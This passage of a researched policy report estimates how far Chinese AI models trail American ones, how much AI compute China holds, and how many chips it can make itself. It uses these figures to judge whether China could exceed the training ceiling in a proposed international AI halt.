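The lag in hacking is shorter in months than these scores suggest. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. American models improved so quickly in this field that a few months separate partial attacks from complete ones. The lag was again larger on long chains of steps. Clark reports in *Import AI 465* that, in the UK AISI work, GLM-5.2 was closest to a model released 4.3 months before it on 70 narrow tests, but only matched one released almost seven months before it on the long network attack.

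### The autumn releases

For more than two months from late July, Chinese laboratories released only smaller, cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new flagships (佘, 2026, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*). Chinese commentators began to wonder whether the country's models could still compete.

On 23 October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives it 55 points and fourth place on the Intelligence Index. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) puts it three points behind the best American model, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) puts it ahead of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September flagship. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computing tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 against 66.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, also released in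 October, came second on Artificial Analysis' hacking index, completing 57% of the tasks.

By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score had dropped to 46 or 47, which put it 11 or 12 points behind the leaders, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A model with fixed weights does not get worse, so the drop must come from a change in the tests, the scoring or the settings. Artificial Analysis had evidently changed its scale before. In April, its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave Kimi K2.6 54 points and GPT-5.5 60, while the much newer leader of October had about 58. Scores from different months therefore can't be compared directly, but the gap on each date is still meaningful. It was six points in April, three in October and about twelve in December.

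EconoTimes also cites the Progress Index, a new measure of how long one model takes to reach a level another reached earlier. On this index, Kimi K3.1 Pro trails a closed American model by 93 days. Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5, so some American companies are further behind the leaders than Moonshot is. Kimi K3's lag was much longer on Epoch AI's index than on the popular one, so Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on hard, unfamiliar tasks is probably longer than three months too.

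The gap may now widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, citing tighter export controls and an American crackdown on distillation. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University had called the gap "narrow and fragile" in September, in the Associated Press's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

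### Disputes over the evidence

**CAISI has an interest in the result.** It is part of the department that administers American export controls, and a long Chinese lag makes those controls look effective. It also runs tests with an obvious political purpose. It reported that an earlier Moonshot model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when prompted in Chinese and 7% in English. That score does not enter the capability estimate, but a Chinese reader could reasonably doubt the testers' neutrality. DeepSeek also cannot check its results on a benchmark that CAISI keeps secret.

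However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests. The strongest reassurance is that estimates from outside the US government are similar. Epoch AI's stricter rule gave a gap of six months for roughly the same period, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data for a gap of four to eight months in general ability. CAISI's estimate of eight months is at the high end of the credible range, so a bias of a month or two is possible, but a much larger one is unlikely.

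**Developers tune their models to public tests.** DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI estimated a gap of eight months. Moonshot published 35 benchmark scores for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them. But scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent skills and none tested serious mathematics. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their makers optimise harder for the public ones. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and so competes with Moonshot, suspects this is true of Kimi K3.

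American companies also choose flattering benchmarks, so the difference is one of degree. Tuning doesn't fully explain the results either, because DeepSeek did badly on CTF-Archive even though it is public. The difficulty and length of the tasks seem to matter as much as whether the benchmark is secret. Some of the tuned abilities are also real. Kimi K3 matched the best American model at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which speeds up AI research.

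**American companies hold back their best models.** Epoch AI and CAISI mostly compare public releases, so the lag looks shorter than it is if American companies keep their strongest systems internal. The best example is Mythos Preview, which CAISI had access to and scored at 80% on PortBench, against 42% for GLM-5.2. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff had been able to use it since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. scaling01 also thinks that more thorough safety testing in the United States may add another month to the true gap. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they have less computing power and so less room to keep a large one idle.

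This objection is correct, but it matters less for a halt than for judging which country is ahead. A secret American model widens the gap between the two countries without making China any less capable, and under a halt its owner would have to stop developing it anyway.

### What a lag implies for a country working alone

Given an assumed growth rate, a lag in months can be converted into a gap in effective compute and put into the formula for how long a holdout would need. If the American frontier's effective compute grows sixfold a year, as in the fast case used earlier, an eight-month lag is a gap of 6^(8/12), or about 3.3 times. China would have to multiply its own effective compute by about 3.3 to reach the level the United States had on the day the halt began.

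| Lag at the start | Gap in effective compute | Time to close it, growing sixfold a year | Threefold | 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8-fold | 4 months | 6.5 months | 1.5 years |
| 8 months | 3.3-fold | 8 months | 13 months | 2.9 years |
| 14 months | 8.1-fold | 14 months | 23 months | 5.2 years |

The last column shows a country whose stock of chips stays constant and whose algorithms improve slowly. Even that country would close an eight-month lag in less than three years. So if the best American models are already close to superintelligence, China could threaten a halt of five years or more under every credible benchmark estimate, except perhaps with the longest lag and the slowest growth.

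If superintelligence is still far off, the lag hardly matters. Suppose it needs a thousand times the effective compute of today's American frontier. A country starting at that frontier would need 17 years if its effective compute grew 1.5-fold a year, and 3.9 years if it grew sixfold. Starting eight months behind would add about three years in the first case and eight months in the second.

The growth rate matters far more, but it can't be estimated from benchmarks, because they record progress that China made while it could still learn from new American models. Benchmarks also don't show how far any country is from superintelligence, since every test consists of tasks that people already know how to set and mark. They do show that Chinese laboratories, using their own chips and staff and whatever they borrow, can build models about as good as the American ones of four to eight months earlier,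 and would begin a halt with that ability.

Whether Chinese models trail by weeks or months may not matter much for the political test. An American government that would refuse to halt while a rival is within a year of catching up has the same reason to refuse whether it believes Fedasiuk or CAISI.

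## Chip counts: how much AI computing power China holds

At the start of 2026, China had roughly 2 million H100e of AI chips inside its borders, about a tenth of the world's total, and its companies rented perhaps another million abroad. A country's chips limit the largest training run it can carry out, which partly determines how long it would need to build superintelligence if it refused to join a halt. These counts are rough, but even the lowest would give China enough chips to exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty many times over.

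### Sales figures, customs records and smuggling cases

Most counts start with chip sales. Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI chips and has sometimes disclosed how many it shipped, so analysts can use revenue and typical prices to estimate the number sold. They then convert the total into H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. Company accounts, capital spending and analysts' reports then show roughly who bought the chips. On this basis, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

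Sales figures miss chips that reached China illegally. They also count chips by owner, not by user, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes, so a chip that a Chinese firm rents from an American one counts as American. Epoch AI also leaves out the smaller Chinese chip designers. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that nine of them, including Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon, together sold about 200,000 H100e.

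Customs records track chips across borders. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. These records show where a shipment landed but not who uses it, and smugglers can lie on the forms. Comparing two countries' records sometimes exposes the smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest known smuggling case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

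Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates total smuggling using evidence from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it lists the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered. In the largest, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed many of them on to China. That would be about 141,000 H100e if all of them reached China. Known cases come to almost 300,000 H100e. Epoch AI then allows for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. Its central guess is that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

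On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers selling banned chips by how many chips each sells in a year. Journalists can find these dealers fairly easily, since selling the chips is legal in China. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e from the export side and 700,000 from the dealer side. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are similar but add little independent support. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure and reached 452,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's dealer calculation borrows CNAS's method. A single court case can also change an estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro charges became public.

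### Why 5% and 10% can both be right

The world had about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so "just over 5%" is a little more than 1 million. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e brings China's stock to nearly 2 million, or nearly 10% of the world total. About a third of that stock is smuggled. China's share would be about 7% with the low smuggling estimate and about 14% with the high one. The customs figure probably includes many smuggled chips, because they can enter China as ordinary server imports. The match is partly luck, though, because the customs series may extend into 2026.

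ChinaTalk counts 1.8 million H100e inside China, but it relies on Epoch AI's data for Nvidia and Huawei. ChinaTalk's *A Demand-Side Analysis* instead starts from the work Chinese chips must be doing. Answering users' requests would keep 237,000 H100e running around the clock. Chips that serve users are busy perhaps 55% of the time, so this takes about 431,000. Training adds another 128,000, for a total of roughly 560,000. *A Demand-Side Analysis* then assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has ever bought are working at a given moment, because many are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation, and so estimates that China has bought 2.8 million H100e.

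ChinaTalk's chip count, which includes rented chips, gives the same number, but the match is weaker evidence than it seems because the total depends on the share of chips assumed to be working. It would be 5.6 million if 10% were working and 1.9 million if 30% were. The training estimate is more useful here. If it is right, China uses only a small share of its chips to build new models, and a determined government could greatly increase that share by moving chips away from chatbots, shopping recommendations and surveillance.

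### Renting foreign chips

Chinese companies that cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips have been able to rent time on them in other countries, though a US rule has restricted this since November 2026. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gives Tencent access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 37,500 H100e, through a Japanese provider. It also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that rented chips are much use for large training runs, because sending data abroad causes delays, but if Carnegie is right, Chinese companies have already used them for such runs.

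Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China rents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. To get the high figure, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. He subtracts the chips of Chinese buyers and of companies that don't sell cloud services, leaving 16 million, and then those that American AI laboratories use, leaving 11 million. After further deductions, about 9 million are available for anyone to rent. Chinese firms share these with every other customer, so 9 million is an upper limit on what they could rent. The low figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it. ChinaTalk's simulation gives about 1 million.

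The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, also estimates China's rented compute at 1 million H100e in 2026 and expects it to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). It estimates China's total, including rented chips, at 4.6 million in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027. Judging by these figures, the newest available, China's stock seems to have grown a good deal since the end of 2025.

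The chips China rents matter less to a halt than the chips it owns, because the rented ones are in other countries. If Malaysia and Japan joined the halt, they could cut off Chinese customers immediately, or let them continue only under monitoring, as MIRI's draft would allow. ChinaTalk's breakdown shows how much computing power China would keep.

| Source of compute | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Available to China outside a halt? |
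|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Yes, but without the maker's support |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | Yes, already without it |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Yes |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Only if the host countries allow it |

China would therefore lose about a third of its compute on the first day of a halt that included the host countries. In the formula for how long a holdout needs, that loss adds only about three months if effective compute is growing sixfold a year, and one year if it is growing 1.5-fold.

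### Counting chips from satellite images

National totals overstate what China could put into one training run. The chips in a run must exchange data constantly, but chips from different makers use different software and connections, so engineers cannot easily combine them. The largest single sites are a better guide to C.

One of them is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate how much power was available for its computers. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, so they identified the cooling units on and around each building and estimated how much heat the units could remove. They excluded one zone of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. To judge whether a building was running, they looked for water vapour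 above the towers and for coloured smears in the images where fans were turning.

Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computers, and three of them were running. Cottier and Bye estimated that the three hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, based on estimates of which chips Huawei had sold four months before each building opened. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an H100, so the site has about 81,000 H100e. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, because satellite images don't show what is inside. By the same method, Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the fourth building will raise the total to 104,000 H100e in December 2026 and that a fifth will raise it to 141,000 in early 2028.

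Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has a larger site, owned by the data centre operator VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it holds 123,000 H100e, possibly for ByteDance, and will reach 388,000 in late 2027. DeepSeek reportedly plans a site of about one gigawatt in the same city, using Huawei chips. Part of it could open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, and nobody has disclosed the size of the chip order. If all that power went to computers as efficient as those expected at Horinger and the VNET site, DeepSeek's site would hold roughly 400,000 to 550,000 H100e.

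These sites also help interpret China's official total. A government speech cited by a ChinaTalk reader put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10²¹ operations a second at the end of 2025. That is 1.6 million H100e if officials count the 16-bit operations common in training, but only 0.8 million if they count 8-bit ones, which an H100 does twice as fast. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, puts Inner Mongolia's share at 2.77 × 10²⁰ operations a second in May 2026, about 17% of the national total. If officials were counting 8-bit operations, Horinger and the VNET site alone would have exceeded Inner Mongolia's share, so the official total is more likely to mean about 1.6 million H100e. This supports the estimate of nearly 2 million, because the two figures could be wrong for quite different reasons.

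Analysts can only measure sites they have found. Cottier and Bye searched the main Chinese data centre regions but examined only several of the top contenders in depth, and Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound. Lists of known machines can also misrepresent national shares. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put China at 15% of the performance on its list, well above its share of chips in Epoch AI's sales data.

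Counting data centres overstates China's AI computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) maps more than 1,000 Chinese data centres with a combined capacity of over 24 gigawatts. At roughly 2 kilowatts per H100e, the ratio at Horinger and the VNET site, all the AI chips in China would use about 4 gigawatts. Most of the remaining capacity serves ordinary computing or stands empty. Chinese builders can finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, so if China stayed out of a halt, it would run short of chips long before it ran short of data centres.

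### How quickly China could pass the training ceiling

MIRI's draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The time a site needs to perform a given number of operations is

time = FLOP / (number of H100e × 10¹⁵ × utilisation)

An H100's peak speed is 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed that chips achieve in practice. Huawei reported 30% for a training run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. At that rate, Horinger would perform 81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 hours and 10²⁶ in about 48 days.

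| Site | 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI's ceiling) | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger (81,000 H100e) | 11 hours | 48 days | 16 months |
| VNET, Ulanqab (123,000) | 8 hours | 31 days | 10 months |
| Colossus 2 (about 1.1 million) | 49 minutes | 3.4 days | 34 days |

Real runs also lose time to failures and restarts. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) assumes that a large Chinese cluster makes progress 40% to 75% of the time. On that assumption, Horinger would need 15 to 29 hours to reach the ceiling and two to four months to reach 10²⁶. Epoch AI rates the site at 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations a second, which would halve the times in the table. But the 910C does not support the 8-bit format that developers like DeepSeek use for training, so the table's slower times are the safer estimate.

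Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it has already trained a model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Cunningham estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP and lasted about 33 days, probably on chips like the 910B. Fifty thousand 910Bs equal about 17,000 H100e. The formula gives 23 days for such a cluster, or 33 if it made progress 70% of the time. By this estimate, LongCat 2.0 used about ten times the compute allowed under the proposed ceiling, with about a fifth of Horinger's computing power and no American chips. Meituan has not published the run's duration or utilisation, so its account is hard to check, but Cunningham finds it technically consistent.

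Chinese hardware is weaker in training than H100e figures suggest. Cunningham estimates that Nvidia's GB300 trains models eight to ten times as fast as a 910C, though its rated speed is only about three times as high. The gap between Horinger and an American site of Nvidia chips is therefore probably larger than the chip counts imply. Even at a third of the assumed speed, however, Horinger would pass the ceiling in less than two days.

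A model can exceed the ceiling without being superintelligent, and MIRI lists some that already do, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. To build superintelligence, a holdout would need to complete a training run of size C*, which is unknown. In 100 days the VNET site could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This equals the value of C in the worked example for how long a holdout needs, so the rows of that table apply to China. If the gap between C and C* is tenfold, superintelligence takes about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms, and if it is a thousandfold, 3 × 10²⁹. A laboratory would also need much more computing than the final run, which Cunningham estimates is perhaps a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model.

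### A relative lead and an absolute ceiling

People who want the United States to win the AI race care about the ratio between American and Chinese compute, and by that measure the American position has improved. The five largest American cloud and internet companies held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's own AI chips alone came to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about as much as China had in total at the start of the year.

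None of this reduced China's own capacity. Horinger grew from 41,000 to 81,000 H100e between May and August. A halt needs China's largest training run to stay below some absolute size, and American purchases don't affect that. If the United States bought ten times as many chips, its lead would be much larger, but a training run at Horinger would still pass MIRI's ceiling in 11 hours.

Denying chips to an unwilling China could not keep it below that ceiling. About 106 H100e running for a year at 30% utilisation would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and China has nearly 20,000 times as many. Destroying 99% of its chips would still leave enough for almost 200 such runs a year. MIRI's limit of 16 H100e per unmonitored site works only where inspectors can enter, so it cannot constrain a country that refuses to take part. A coalition could at most hope to keep China below C*. If C* is 10²⁷ FLOP, one existing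 Chinese site could reach it in less than a year. If it is 10³⁰, the same site would need more than 800 years at today's speed, so the outcome would depend on how fast China's computing power grows.

A large lead in compute also produces a smaller lead in ability than one might expect. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much training compute as China, but that Chinese models are only 6.5 months behind. If effective compute grew sixfold a year and ability depended only on training compute, a 16-fold gap would put China about 19 months behind. The think tank attributes part of the difference to distillation from American models. Distillation would help China less during a halt, so its shortage of chips would probably hold it back more than it does now.

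The difference between the two measures also makes a halt without China hard to accept in Washington. MIRI admits that its agreement would give up the American technological lead. If American training stopped and China's compute kept nearly doubling each year, as the Institute for Progress forecasts for one year, China would close a 16-fold gap in a little over four years. Chips of American design, including rented ones, make up about 65% of China's 2027 total in that forecast, so a coalition that cut them off would slow the growth considerably. But an American government that regards its lead as protection would still see it shrink every year, even if China were nowhere near superintelligence.

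## Supply-chain forecasts: how many AI chips China can make for itself

If a coalition cut China off from foreign chips, China would have only its existing stock and whatever its own factories could make. In 2026, Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, will make about 880,000 H100e, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Without foreign memory, it would make about 500,000. Forecasts range from 1 million H100e in 2028 to as many as 18 million in 2030, depending mainly on how fast China's memory factories grow.

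### The parts of an AI chip and who makes them in China

A chip factory makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers, then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the data. Packaging joins them on a slab of dense wiring. Yield is the share of dies that work. Since defects fall at random across a wafer, large dies have much lower yields than small ones.

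Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuits onto wafers with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and none has reached China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses the previous generation, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which focus light through a layer of water. To print details too small for one exposure, SMIC exposes the same layer several times, which is slow and ruins more chips. According to the journal American Affairs, SMIC is under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing ASML's machines beyond their intended limits, with low and inconsistent yields.

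| Part | Main Chinese suppliers | Distance from the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | SMIC | Half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips |
| HBM | CXMT, and the smaller XMC | Two generations behind |
| Packaging | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian | A relative strength, after decades of work for foreign firms |
| Lithography machines | Shanghai Aishengna, SMEE, Yuliangsheng | About five immersion DUV machines in 2026, against 130 from ASML; no commercial EUV machine |

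### Epoch AI's model of Huawei in 2026

The most detailed forecast, by Epoch AI, starts from memory because it is the scarcest part. It estimates how many chips Huawei could make with the memory from each source open to it, then converts those chips into H100 equivalents (H100e). Huawei's new Ascend 950 equals about 0.5 H100e, down from 0.76 for its predecessor, the 910C, because Huawei gave it smaller logic dies, probably to improve yields at SMIC.

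| Source of memory | Chip | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR, an ordinary low-power memory, probably from CXMT | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Stockpiled Samsung HBM, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 870,000 |

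The last column is recalculated from the rounded ratios, and its total is close to Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100e. Huawei will make about a quarter as many chips, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, for about 1/25 of Nvidia's total computing power. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's ranges most favorable to Huawei, that share reaches only 6%.

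The stockpile in the second row is a one-time supply, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. The fourth row is the least certain. Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory, and calls it a scenario rather than an estimate.

The third row matters most if China is on its own, and it may be too high. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that, as late as 25 November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, yet Huawei was selling chips with its own brand of HBM without naming the manufacturer. Either a Chinese factory is quietly supplying Huawei, or more of that memory is foreign than Epoch AI assumed. Huawei denies a rumour that it runs its own memory factories with the state-controlled company SwaySure (*Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?*, 2026). Huawei will present its own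 HBM design in February 2027, but how close it is to commercial production is unknown (TechNode, *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix*, 2026).

### Why memory binds first and chip performance later

To estimate what China could sustain, Epoch AI counted only Chinese HBM, leaving out the stockpile and smuggled memory. It used the research firm SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to HBM each month: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It allowed five months for a wafer to become a finished chip, and assumed that Huawei's share of CXMT's output would fall from 75% to 65% as rival Chinese designers bought more. On these assumptions, Huawei would make around 1 million H100e in 2028. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million that year, and Huawei's share would stay around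 1% throughout the forecast.

The causes of the gap change over those years. Epoch AI divides them into how much usable memory each company gets and how much computing power it pairs with each gigabyte.

| | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73-fold | 2.7-fold | About 200-fold |
| 2028 | 11-fold | 9-fold | About 100-fold |

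In 2026, Huawei has logic dies it cannot use because it lacks memory. By 2028, CXMT should be making far more HBM with better yields, but Nvidia's chips will do much more arithmetic per gigabyte of memory. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, has transistors about twice as dense as SMIC's and will keep that lead until 2030, and its larger packages hold more silicon. Huawei could also pair more logic with each gigabyte, but SMIC would then have to produce more wafers, and logic dies could become the scarce part.

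The 1% figure understates what China can make without foreign parts, because it leaves out the Ascend 950PR, whose memory probably comes from CXMT. Including that chip raises Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese memory to about 500,000 H100e, four times what Chinese HBM alone supports. Huawei designed the 950PR to process users' prompts, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer. It would be a poor choice for training a large model, but a government that wanted to train one could serve users partly with 950PRs and move its HBM chips to training.

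If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM in 2028 as China could supply, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise to about 11 million H100e. That would be only 11% of Nvidia's output, but over five times the entire stock China held at the start of 2026. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

### 2030 and LogicFolding

Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030 assumes that Chinese factories could process 2 million memory wafers a month, compared with other estimates of 1.4 million, and would use 30% of them for high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China's HBM capacity would then be 18 times the level expected at the end of 2026, which would let Huawei make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips a year.

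SMIC could probably supply the logic for this, though with little to spare. The Ascend 950 uses about 800 square millimetres of logic to provide half an H100e, and SMIC's next process should be about 20% denser. If half the area of each wafer ended up in working chips, making 12 to 18 million H100e a year would take roughly 37,000 to 56,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's total advanced capacity at 80,000 wafers a month in 2027, so AI chips would use half to two-thirds of it, leaving the rest for phone makers and other customers.

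Huawei also hopes to get round SMIC's limits from 2030 by stacking two logic dies. Its technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between the dies and bonds their copper pads together. This fits up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and lets some signals travel a short distance between the dies instead of across the chip. By 2031, Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4-nanometre process, the generation TSMC plans to start making in 2029.

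Huawei is starting with phone chips because small dies are easier to stack. If 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work at the same defect density. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work, but only about 1% of the AI stacks. AI chips are also harder to stack because they produce far more heat. Huawei reports that its first folded phone chip, in 2026, is 54% denser and uses 41% less power. The first AI chip to use the technique, the Ascend 990, should follow in 2030.

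China can buy most of the tools for bonding two layers because export controls don't cover them. The controls do cover tools that Huawei would need to improve yields and to stack the three or more layers that the 2031 target requires. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser logic in 2028, so LogicFolding is unlikely to close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. The technique would still matter if China stayed out of a halt, because it raises computing power without EUV machines.

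### How earlier forecasts turned out

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report from late 2025 (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), explained how Huawei had made so many chips while SMIC was struggling. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of export controls. China had also collected 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement of an American ban and its enforcement. An Ascend 910C takes eight stacks, so the memory was enough for about 1.6 million chips. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to replace the TSMC dies without difficulty, but nobody in China could yet replace the memory. It forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips, whereas Huawei could have made over 5 million with enough HBM.

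In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, McGuire estimated computing power by multiplying chips' published specifications by assumed production. His median case had Huawei making 400,000 chips in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and his high case doubled each figure. Even in the high case, Huawei's computing power fell relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027, because Nvidia's best chip would by then be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's. McGuire was arguing against selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, and the widening gap supported his case.

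| Forecast | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 (all Chinese AI chips) | 200,000 | None given |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 with Chinese HBM only |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Later count or estimate | 812,000 (IDC) | 1.5 million (Epoch AI) |

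The 2025 count comes from the market research firm IDC, as reported in Wallstreetcn's *华为“韬定律”新进展* (2026). SemiAnalysis's forecast was almost exactly right, and McGuire's aggressive case was closer than his median. The Commerce Department's forecast covered all Chinese companies, for which IDC counted about 1.65 million chips. If the department meant finished chips, its forecast was too low by a factor of about eight. It may have been more accurate about what China could make by itself, since the 910C chips that Huawei sold that year contained dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

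For 2026, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI give similar estimates of how many AI chips Chinese-made HBM could supply, at 250,000 to 300,000 and 240,000 respectively. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because Epoch AI took its wafer figures for CXMT from SemiAnalysis. The important omission was Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which was designed around slower memory that SemiAnalysis had mentioned as an alternative but dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. That chip brought the number Huawei could make without foreign memory to almost a million, over three times the SemiAnalysis range.

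In September 2026, Huawei also moved its own schedule forward, promising one version of the Ascend 960, the 960DT, for the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early. McGuire had expected no Huawei chip better than the H200 before the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027. In *China's chip push gains momentum*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Ma (2026) writes that the earlier launch and CXMT's new generation of memory chips show a growing capacity to innovate along the whole supply chain. But an earlier launch is little guide to how many chips buyers can get. Huawei admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

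So far, analysts have been better at forecasting how Huawei would compare with Nvidia than how it would respond to a shortage. Whether a halt would work depends more on Huawei's response.

### Many weak chips and cheap power

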